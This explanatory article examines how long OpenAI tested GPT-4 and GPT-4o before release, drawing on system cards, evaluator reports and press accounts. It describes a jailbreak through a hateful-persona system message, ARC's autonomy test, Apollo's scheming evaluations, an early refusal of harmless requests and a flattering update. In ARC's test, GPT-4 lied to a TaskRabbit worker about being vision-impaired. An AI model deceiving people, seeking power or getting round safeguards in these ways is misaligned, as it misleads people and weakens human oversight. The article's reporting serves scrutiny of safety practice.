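# How long OpenAI tested its models before release, from GPT-4 to GPT-5

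## What does the length of safety testing measure?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released a series of large language models between March 2023 and August 2025. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The series ran from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and included GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. Before these launches, OpenAI's staff and outside testers looked for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour in the models.

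A testing window is the period in which a named group could test a model before release. One launch has several windows, some lasting months and some only days, and OpenAI does not regularly publish how long any of them lasted.

The question matters to OpenAI's own account of how it keeps people safe. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases successive models to the public and uses what it learns from each to make the next safer. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) credits this practice with improving the company's safety work. But some harms are too serious to learn about from the public's experience, and preventing those depends heavily on the tests before release.

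### From a trained model to a public one

A model learns most of what it knows in one very large training run. OpenAI then trains it further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and, for models such as o1 and o3, reason at length before answering. During training, engineers save versions of the model called checkpoints, and the checkpoint a tester receives may behave differently from the one the public gets. Because this further training can continue after testing has begun, the end of training has no precise date.

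Staff run internal tests on the checkpoints, and many of these tests are automatic. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes a typical set. A program graded the models' answers to a standard list of harmful requests and to a harder one, then calculated the share of answers that broke no rule. OpenAI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. Once a test like this exists, running it again on a new checkpoint should take little time.

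Red teaming is a structured attempt by people or programs to find a model's flaws by making it misbehave. It usually takes longer when human experts do it. To test how o3 handles images, outside red teamers compared answers from several unnamed models side by side and judged which was least safe. OpenAI gave them new checkpoints during the exercise and pooled the results, so the scores do not describe any single version. Early findings can still be useful. According to *OpenAI safety update* (2024), staff turned weaknesses in early GPT-4o checkpoints into tests for later ones.

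Safety testing also includes the Preparedness evaluations, which fall under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written rules for measuring severe risks and deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. GPT-4 came out before the framework existed. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk stayed above "Medium" after safeguards. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took effect with o3. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It closely tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model is High in biology, for instance, if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful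 help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

OpenAI uses two kinds of evidence to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Every model that the rules cover goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests for which staff set a warning score in advance. "Deep dives" are slower and may involve expert red teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators, but OpenAI does not require one for every launch. OpenAI said it relied on automation because it was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up.

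A good deal also depends on elicitation, the work of prompting, equipping or further training a model so that a test shows what it can really do. OpenAI's rules call for a variant that almost never refuses, with the best available tools around it. Even so, the company treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. (The rulebook is changing again. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), rated a model Critical for the first time. The launches up to GPT-5 fall under the older versions or under none.)

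Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test a model. Four of them recur in the history of these launches:

- METR is a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. It is best known for estimating how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete on its own.
- Apollo Research looks for deception, sabotage and "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers or users do not share.
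- The UK AI Security Institute, which had "Safety" in its name until 2025, is a government body. It tested o3 for cyber, chemical and biological abilities and for autonomy, and also tried an early version of the safeguards.
- Its US counterpart sits in the Commerce Department, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was the US AI Safety Institute when it tested o3, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) gives its next name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name that appears in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

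In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises independent evaluation only where it judges that a launch warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Independent testing can also come after a release. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o after OpenAI had released its text version.

The results of the Preparedness evaluations go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group reads a report on the model's abilities and, if the model has crossed a threshold, another on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger protections, but it cannot stop a launch. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. Company leadership appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee oversees these decisions, and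 the board can reverse them.

OpenAI does not commit to a minimum number of days at any point in this process. Neither the 2025 framework nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets one. In its May 2024 safety update, OpenAI said it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches", but did not say how much.

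With the launch comes the system card, the document in which OpenAI reports a model's safety tests and safeguards.

### Five periods in one launch

Because these steps overlap, people can get very different testing times for the same launch. In a hypothetical example, a company finishes a model's main training run on 6 January and releases the model on 7 July.

| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
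| End of training to release | 6 January to 7 July | Six months |
| Recruitment and access of expert red teamers | Invitations from 20 January; access from 3 March to 23 June | 22 weeks, 16 of them with access |
| An outside evaluator's access | 10 June to 24 June | Two weeks |
| Preparedness evaluations on the near-final model | 24 June to 1 July | One week |
| Last checkpoint tested to release | 23 June to 7 July | Two weeks |

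The company can truthfully say that it spent six months making the model safer, since it was red teaming the model and training its behaviour for most of that time. An employee who ran the Preparedness evaluations can tell a reporter, just as truthfully, that the team had one week, and the outside evaluator will write "two weeks" in its report. A newspaper that used the company's figure for this launch and the employee's figure for the next one could report that testing had fallen from six months to a week, even if the two schedules were identical.

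The last row of the table measures how long the developers could go on changing the model after anyone had last tested it, so here a longer period is worse. In the invented launch, the near-final checkpoint dates from 23 June, so if engineers adjusted the model's refusals on 3 July, nobody tested the result. The outside evaluator tested an even older checkpoint, from 9 June, four weeks before release. How much this matters depends on what changed, which outsiders seldom learn. An evaluator may also have had the final version without reporting on it. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates of o3, but the METR results in the system card come from earlier checkpoints.

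A law that set a testing period would have to settle the same ambiguities. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes a compulsory wait before a company may use a new model internally, and notes that the wait could be counted from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version in use. The end of the testing period is also uncertain, because a company's staff may be using a model well before the public can. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own tests.

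Even a well-defined window measures only the time available for testing. Access seven days before launch does not guarantee seven days of evaluation, as miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Testers may spend the first days setting up and the last writing, and a week may include only five working days. How much they can evaluate also depends on how many testers there are and what the developer lets them see.

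### Where the figures come from

System cards are the best evidence of which tests OpenAI ran and what the scores were, but much weaker evidence of how long testing took. In its 2025 framework, the company promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model, but not the duration of testing. The o3 card is typical. It gives the length of METR's evaluation but not of those by Apollo, the security company Pattern Labs or the two government institutes, and it mentions "early" and "near final" checkpoints without dating them. Cards also change after launch, and even their publication dates need checking. OpenAI's website dates the o3 card to 1 March 2024, more than a year before the version of the framework under which OpenAI wrote it.

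Evaluators' own reports are usually better on this point, because evaluators can say when they received a checkpoint, what they could not see and when they stopped. But they cannot establish how long OpenAI's staff tested the model, or what changed after their own access ended.

OpenAI also has some influence over outside assessors. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company explains that they sign confidentiality agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish, to protect secrets and check facts. It offers all of them payment, which some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. This is no reason to doubt the published dates, but it means that an evaluator's silence about time is only weak evidence that they were satisfied with the time allowed. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*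 (2026) that OpenAI has since asked for time to fix what assessors find before they publish it.

Anonymous sources in the press can reveal what neither kind of document will contain, such as a deadline that managers imposed or a team's belief that it had too little time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) mentions reports from that year, based on such sources, that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Readers usually cannot tell which of the five periods a source means, or whether the source knew about more than one team's work. Agreement among several sources makes it more likely that something happened, but it can establish how many days it lasted only if they describe the same period.

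When the company denies such a story, outsiders may be unable to tell who is right. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the month before. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) had to include both accounts.

OpenAI's statements outside the system cards have the opposite weakness, because OpenAI puts its name to them but chooses what to count. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which companies describe their own practices, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's red teamers had access to versions of the model for "several months" before deployment. The statement doesn't specify how long anyone had access to the version released to the public.

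The list by miclchen gathers public figures for how long outside testers had access to models from OpenAI and two of its competitors. Miclchen compiled it with an AI model, checked some entries by hand and tells readers to go back to the original sources. The list includes only launches for which somebody disclosed a specific or approximate length of access, so it cannot show how long outside testers normally get. It does not cover OpenAI's internal evaluations.

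## What happened in the six months before GPT-4 was released?

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Most of what outsiders know about this period comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which the company published with the model and has since revised. The company had no published thresholds to test against, because its Preparedness Framework came out nine months after the release. OpenAI's staff and a group of outside experts tested the areas where they thought problems were most likely.

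OpenAI evidently used "finished training" to mean the end of the first large run, in which the model learned to predict text from the internet. The later training, which taught the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, continued while the testers were testing it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | The main training run ends; OpenAI begins recruiting outside experts and planning the release |
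| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which runs on an older model |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens its new Bing chat, which runs on an early GPT-4, to a limited group of users |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI's staff run adversarial tests on the launch version |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

More than 50 outside experts took part in the testing, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI thanked 41 testers by name and noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. The company acknowledged that it had drawn mainly on people with university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced what they looked for. It did not state in the system card when each expert started, how many hours they worked or when their access ended. None could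 have had more than seven months, and some may have had far less.

### Finding faults and repairing them

OpenAI tested GPT-4 in rounds. Staff guessed which areas were riskiest, experts probed those areas, engineers added a safeguard, and the experts tested again. The experts first used early versions of the model, then later versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI also ran automated tests on successive checkpoints for hate speech, self-harm advice and help with crime.

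In one case, an expert told an early version of GPT-4 that someone had found a new way to make a dangerous chemical at home, and that a plain-language description followed. The expert included no description, and the model wrote one, with steps and a chemical scheme. OpenAI collected more training data on such requests, and the released model refused the same prompt.

OpenAI made these fixes mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write example answers and rank the system's own attempts, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions become the reward in further training. OpenAI found that where its instructions to the human graders had been vague, GPT-4 would still comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

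To close these gaps, OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade GPT-4's answers during training. The grader received an answer and a written rubric, and classified the answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. GPT-4 earned a reward for refusing requests that OpenAI knew were harmful, but not for refusing requests that OpenAI knew were safe. Some of the training prompts came from the red teamers. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into nearly identical harmless ones, to teach GPT-4 to tell the two apart.

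Some of the experts' work was slow by nature, and running a standard list of prompts overnight would not have produced the same findings. One red teamer connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the scientific literature, looking up molecules, planning syntheses and checking suppliers' catalogues, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The tester then tried to order one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. The drug was harmless, but OpenAI pointed out that someone could repeat the procedure with a dangerous compound.

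### What changed between the early version and the launch version

The card compares "GPT-4-early", which could follow instructions but had very few safeguards, with "GPT-4-launch", which had gone through the further training described above. OpenAI left the raw model out of the comparison because the experts had found it hard to work with.

GPT-4-early named websites that sell unlicensed guns, while GPT-4-launch apologised and refused. The training also corrected excessive caution. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version refused on health grounds, and a later one suggested discount shops and duty-free. Other faults remained. When asked to write an antisemitic statement that Twitter would not remove, GPT-4-launch produced a polite sentence expressing dislike of Jewish people. It also complied with a request for a program that scores attractiveness by gender and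 race. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) highlighted that example in its discussion of the card. OpenAI chose all of these examples by hand, so they illustrate kinds of failure but don't show how common each one was.

By OpenAI's scores, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the previous model, to answer forbidden requests, and it handled sensitive ones, such as requests for medical advice, according to policy 29% more often. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, put GPT-4's refusal rate for forbidden content above 99%. These are large improvements, but the comparison is with an older and weaker model. The same scores for GPT-4-early would show more clearly how much of the gain came from the months spent fixing the model, but OpenAI did not give them alongside these.

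OpenAI also released the model knowing that some attacks still worked. A developer could write a system message, a standing instruction for the whole conversation, telling GPT-4 to adopt a hateful persona for academic purposes. OpenAI published an example and called this one of the most effective ways to get around the model's safeguards at the time.

OpenAI tested the launch version of GPT-4 for a much shorter time than the model as a whole. It says it did its internal adversarial testing of this version, GPT-4-launch, on Friday 10 March, and it released the model the following Tuesday. Staff had already tested several similar versions, so the system was not entirely new to them. But if they had found a serious problem that Friday, they would have had only the weekend and Monday to fix it or call off the launch.

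### The Alignment Research Center's test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether a program built around GPT-4, running on a rented cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down without its developers' help. ARC is a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR.

ARC placed GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it write commands, run code, reason step by step in text and hand tasks to fresh copies of itself. ARC told the model that it was running on a cloud server and had the goal of gaining power. According to ARC's description of the method, which a commenter copied into *GPT-4*, a discussion of the launch on the forum LessWrong, the researchers first had the model write plans and judged whether these could plausibly work. They then went through individual steps one at a time, such as renting a server with the money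 in a crypto wallet. A researcher supervised, ran the model's commands and added the results to its next prompt.

The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding the program's traces. In a task that became famous, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exchange is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie in the middle of a task, but much weaker evidence that it could act alone, since a researcher was overseeing each step.

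ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the whole task, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own. But the test had two large gaps. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), which might have brought out abilities that prompting alone did not. It also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions, so the later improvements made ARC's negative result less reassuring. OpenAI wrote in the card that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the launched model reliably, but it released the model without these steps.

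FAS reported that ARC called its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". A commenter writing on ARC's behalf in the *GPT-4* discussion described the evaluations mainly as practice in how to run such tests before much depended on the results. Other readers there worried that the test was dangerous because it gave a possibly power-seeking program money and internet access. The replies were that dozens of users were probably already connecting GPT-4 to the internet with less control and monitoring than ARC had, and that underestimating a model was a bigger risk than an accident during an evaluation. These replies seem right for GPT-4, but they would be weaker for a model that OpenAI had not already decided to release.

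OpenAI did not publish the dates of ARC's access to GPT-4. ARC's test is the best-known outside test of the model, but its length cannot be compared with the time outside evaluators got with later models.

### Six months or eight?

OpenAI has described the length of this period in slightly different words. On launch day, it said it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4", using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2023). In April, it wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent "more than 6 months" working on the model after training. In June, Altman gave the same figure for evaluating, testing and improving the system.

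In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI once wrote that it had spent "eight months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", according to a passage quoted by readers in the *GPT-4* discussion. One reason it gave was its concern that companies would race each other and cut safety standards. The version on OpenAI's website has "six months" in the same sentence, and an added footnote explains that some safety work, such as testing earlier checkpoints, began even sooner.

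OpenAI posted at least five versions of the paper between 15 March 2023 and March 2024. The version with "six months" also mentions DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI launched in autumn 2023, so it must be later than the one readers quoted at launch. OpenAI does not explain the change in that version.

Both figures are close. OpenAI wrote that it had been working on GPT-4 and its deployment plan "since early August", a little over seven months before the release on 14 March. Counting August and March as full months gives eight, and "more than six" is also true. The new footnote suggests that OpenAI had settled on a narrower count that left out the earliest work, though it may also have been matching the card to its announcement. Either way, the change from eight months to six was a revision to the card and does not mean that OpenAI cut GPT-4's testing short.

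The more important question is whether these months delayed the release at all. A forum comment, *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, sets out two possibilities. OpenAI might have had GPT-4 ready in the autumn and held it back for testing. Or OpenAI might have needed those months to train a raw text predictor into a usable product, while red teaming went on in parallel and added little delay. The commenter guesses that this sort of training always takes about a fifth of development time, but labels the guess as speculation.

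Most of the six months was probably development and some of it was delay, but OpenAI has never published how the time was divided. The training that made GPT-4 refuse requests for weapons was part of the same process that made it follow instructions and invent fewer facts, and OpenAI would have wanted those improvements anyway. But the company also said it had "waited", and gave concern about racing as a reason, which implies that it could have launched sooner.

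In its April post, OpenAI added that future systems might sometimes need more time before release than GPT-4 had. Because of that statement, later and shorter testing periods looked like a retreat from its earlier position.

### The forecasters' advice

Because it worried about racing, OpenAI also recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction competitions. It asked them how changing aspects of the launch, such as timing, publicity or pricing model, would affect measurable signs that AI development was speeding up. They predicted that a further six-month delay and a quieter launch than GPT-3's would each reduce this acceleration.

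OpenAI responded to the point about publicity by saying that its recent launches had taught it that keeping quiet does little when a product has striking new abilities that anyone can try. It did not explain why it decided against the further delay. The company called its forecasting methods experimental and did not publish the size of the predicted effect, so the benefit of waiting may have been small. The forecast was also about competition between developers, so it is not evidence that GPT-4's tests were too short. Still, people OpenAI had chosen had advised it that launching in September 2023 would reduce a risk it said it took seriously.

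### GPT-4 before its release

Many people had used GPT-4 before its launch on 14 March. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, opened its new Bing chat to a limited group on 7 February, and confirmed on launch day that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 customised for search. A reader in the *GPT-4* discussion said this explained why Bing had felt more capable than ChatGPT. OpenAI thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams in the *Technical Report* for helping with "safe deployment".

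In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had run an earlier trial in 2022, testing an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body that was supposed to review such releases. The account came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on the racing forecasts. Microsoft first denied it and later confirmed it.

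Bing chat opened about six months after early August, so Altman's "more than 6 months" before the model became publicly available only just holds if Bing counts. The period was even shorter for the users in India. Bing's version differed from GPT-4-launch, and Microsoft had its own safety staff, but the public was using a GPT-4 model while OpenAI was still fixing its own version.

The six months used as a baseline for later launches cover only the time between the end of GPT-4's main training run and its release. A complaint that OpenAI tested the final version of a later model only days before launch would also apply to GPT-4 in March 2023.

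GPT-4's outside testers had the clear advantage of starting early enough to change the model. An expert who found a way to extract a chemical recipe could report it, see OpenAI train against it, and try again on the next version. Some problems also take time to find. A tester told the press in 2025 that one dangerous capability of GPT-4 was discovered only two months into testing. An evaluator who starts in the last week can still warn the company, which then has to choose between postponing the launch and releasing the model with the fault.

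## Was GPT-4o really tested in a single week?

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that takes text, sound, images and video as input and answers in text, sound or images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, it replies to speech in about a third of a second on average, which is similar to how quickly people reply in conversation. On English text and code it only matched GPT-4 Turbo, an existing model, but cost half as much to use.

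Two months after GPT-4o's release, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. In August, OpenAI published dates showing that outside experts had tested GPT-4o for almost four months. Both accounts appear to be accurate, because they describe different testers working on different versions of the model. The longer test largely covered a voice feature that OpenAI did not release in May.

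### The week before the launch

The Post's article, which the Sun Journal reprinted in full, relied on three people who withheld their names for fear of retaliation. They said some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the Preparedness evaluations to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company invited staff to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before testing began, and the testers finished in a single week despite complaints from employees.

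The party is weak evidence about the quality of the tests. Companies book parties in advance, and many of the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. They complained that OpenAI had treated its new safety rules as an afterthought.

OpenAI did not dispute the length. A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that the evaluations had taken one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, though the schedule had been "squeezed". He also described what the team had done to prepare:

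- In April, when he realised that time would be tight, he agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
- A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing the moment it received the model.
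- It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which would review the results, that there would be little time to analyse them.

The dry runs and bookings make the single week look better, because testers with working software and evaluators ready can do much more in seven days than testers who start from nothing. But preparation helps less with interpreting the results, and the team was telling reviewers to expect a rush for that stage.

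The fallback plan would have worked well if the last stage of training had introduced a danger, because OpenAI could have launched the earlier version instead. It would have helped less if both versions had the same fault and the earlier tests had missed it. The plan also did not change the launch date.

Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. The Preparedness team member stood by the tests, but said the team had told itself "Let's not do it again" and was rethinking its whole approach.

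### What the Preparedness team tested

OpenAI wrote in the card that it had run Preparedness evaluations throughout the model's development, "including a final sweep before model launch". That sweep is probably the week of testing in the Post's story. The rules at the time covered four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own.

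In the cyber tests, GPT-4o tried 172 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the puzzles at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. To test autonomy, OpenAI gave the model tasks it would need to complete to copy itself and gain resources. The model completed some of the steps but failed the full tasks in all 100 trials. A computer can run tests like these around the clock. With scores this low, a few more days of the same tests would probably not have changed the ratings.

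For the biology tests, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, from GPT-4o or from a special version trained not to refuse. The company rated the risk low. It did not say when it had run each test, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this work fell in the final week. At least one study can hardly have fitted into that week, because researchers testing how persuasive the voice version was surveyed more than 3,800 people and questioned them again a week later.

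### Four months of red teaming

The longer figure comes from OpenAI's work with more than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They had access to successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, or from about ten weeks before the launch to about six weeks after it.

The work had four phases. In the first, ten people tested early checkpoints in one-question conversations. In the second, 30 people tested versions with the first safeguards and with image input. In the third, 65 people tested improved safeguards on later versions, including candidates for release. In the last, 65 people held live conversations with the final candidates through the iPhone app. OpenAI did not date the phases. On 21 May, eight days after the launch, OpenAI put the number of outside experts at more than 70, so some of the 100 probably joined later.

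OpenAI asked the testers to concentrate on risks that came with speech. They also tested text and images, where the company reported no risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4 and its image-reading version. But ten weeks of looking for misbehaviour is not a substitute for the Preparedness evaluations.

| Testers | What they tested | When |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | Successive versions, with an emphasis on speech | Early March to late June |
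| OpenAI's Preparedness team | Versions made during development | Dates not published |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team | The version meant for launch | About a week, shortly before 13 May |
| METR and Apollo Research | GPT-4o | Between 13 May and 8 August |

The single week is therefore better compared with the one Friday of adversarial testing on GPT-4's launch version than with the six months that OpenAI claimed for GPT-4. The final version of GPT-4o had slightly more time than that Friday, and staff had formal thresholds to test it against. It is fairer to complain that GPT-4o's outside red teamers had ten weeks, when GPT-4's could begin up to seven months before its release.

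### What OpenAI held back

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released to the public in May answered only in text. Held told the Post that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Decoder reported that the voice function would not arrive until the autumn because safety tests were still under way. By August a limited group of users had the voice function.

OpenAI used the extra months to make fixes much like those it had made to GPT-4. Testers found that GPT-4o would occasionally imitate the voice of the person talking to it. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's. OpenAI trained it to use only preset voices made with actors, and added a program that cuts off the reply if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation. After further training, GPT-4o also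 correctly refused to identify a speaker 98% of the time, up from 83%.

Some problems were still unresolved in August. Background noise, echoes and interruptions seemed to weaken the safeguards, though OpenAI's evidence for this was anecdotal. Some early users had also spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it ("This is our last day together"), and the company said it needed to study how such attachments develop over longer periods.

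The delay is good evidence that OpenAI would postpone a feature when it thought the risks were new. It is weak evidence about OpenAI's handling of the text version, which hundreds of millions of people could use before METR and Apollo had reported on it.

METR gave a simple program built on GPT-4o 77 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and compared its results with those of people working under time limits. The tasks ranged from converting a data file, which could take an expert five minutes, to training a program to classify monkey sounds, which would take almost 16 hours. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Apollo used 14 tasks to test whether the model could reason about itself and about others' beliefs, two abilities a model would need in order to scheme. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about what other people believed but poor at using such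 reasoning while carrying out a task. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

These results were reassuring but came too late to affect the decision to launch. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and Apollo would be among four groups evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company.

### Nine days, and a dispute about persuasion

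The Wall Street Journal revisited the launch on 27 September 2024. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* summarises the article as an account of departures, rushed launches and inadequate testing. According to a longer summary by the technology site Beebom, researchers had nine days for GPT-4o's safety evaluations, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Further analysis after the release found that the model exceeded OpenAI's standard for persuasion.

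Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) used several of their own sources to confirm parts of this timeline in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, a report for the business magazine Fortune. One source said safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches to give them more time, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not move. Testing was not entirely complete or verified when GPT-4o came out, though the team's preliminary judgement was that the model was safe.

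Nine days and one week may be the same period. The nine days before Monday 13 May would run from Saturday 4 May to Sunday 12 May and contain one working week. The Journal's figure may also cover more safety work than the Preparedness evaluations alone. None of these accounts gives a start date, so this is a guess.

The dispute over persuasion is harder to resolve. Kahn and colleagues reported that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told coworkers that the risk might be "high". A confirmed "high" rating would have ruled out release without further safeguards.

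OpenAI's published rating was medium. In its text study, people read articles by GPT-4o or talked to it about political topics, and researchers compared the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it was more persuasive in three of the twelve comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, these results put it marginally above low.

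OpenAI rated the voice version low risk for persuasion. Conversations with it shifted people's opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person, and its audio clips shifted them 78% as much as human recordings. A week later, most of the effect had disappeared for both the model and the humans.

OpenAI told Fortune that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's real risk. The published results fit this explanation fairly well, since a model that only matches professional writers does not look close to the next threshold. But a test with longer conversations or better prompts might have found more, and OpenAI did not explain the flaw to Fortune. In the persuasion section of the system card, OpenAI mentions neither the higher ratings nor the flaw. According to Beebom, researchers also worked on a fix after the release. That would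 be odd if they already knew the test was wrong, though they may have started before anyone found the error.

The company also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. It said this before the April 2025 update that made the model flatter its users, and before the lawsuits over GPT-4o. Safe use on that scale is useful evidence about obvious failures but much weaker evidence about persuasion, because people whose opinions a chatbot has changed may not notice and have little reason to report it.

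Even if OpenAI is right about the flaw, the episode suggests that the testers needed more time. The same model scored at the bottom of "medium" in one set of tests and "high" in another, so at least one result was badly wrong. If the high rating had appeared on Friday 10 May, the team would have had one weekend to find the error, switch to the earlier version or argue for a delay.

More time might not have been enough. An AI researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk that a model will help with a weapon or a cyberattack. By then OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework.

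### The launch date came first

Both sets of reporters found that OpenAI had set the launch date before it had the test results. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google, which was due to present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, so it scheduled its own event for the day before.

OpenAI denied this, saying that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to accept in full, because a member of its own Preparedness team knew in April that the testing schedule would be tight, before the team had the model it was going to test. If readiness alone had decided the release date, OpenAI could have moved it then.

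Two former employees had already described safety work at OpenAI in similar terms. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" work done to meet a shipping date. He told a podcast that he "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI", The Decoder reported.

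Neither statement is direct evidence about the GPT-4o tests. Saunders left in February 2024, before the outside red teaming began, and Leike's team was separate from the one that ran the Preparedness evaluations. But the statements do show that the pressure began before this launch. Fortune (2024) reported that by August about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had also left within a few months.

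GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had published five months earlier. The company had also promised the White House in 2023 to test new models rigorously, and Held cited the GPT-4o tests as part of keeping that promise. But the promise was voluntary, and OpenAI had written the framework itself. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were faithfully following such policies.

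OpenAI followed the main steps of its policy in May 2024. Staff ran the evaluations, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed them, and the model received a rating that allowed its release. The policy made release depend on the results, but the company's leaders had already chosen a release date, and the people producing and reviewing the results had to work to it.

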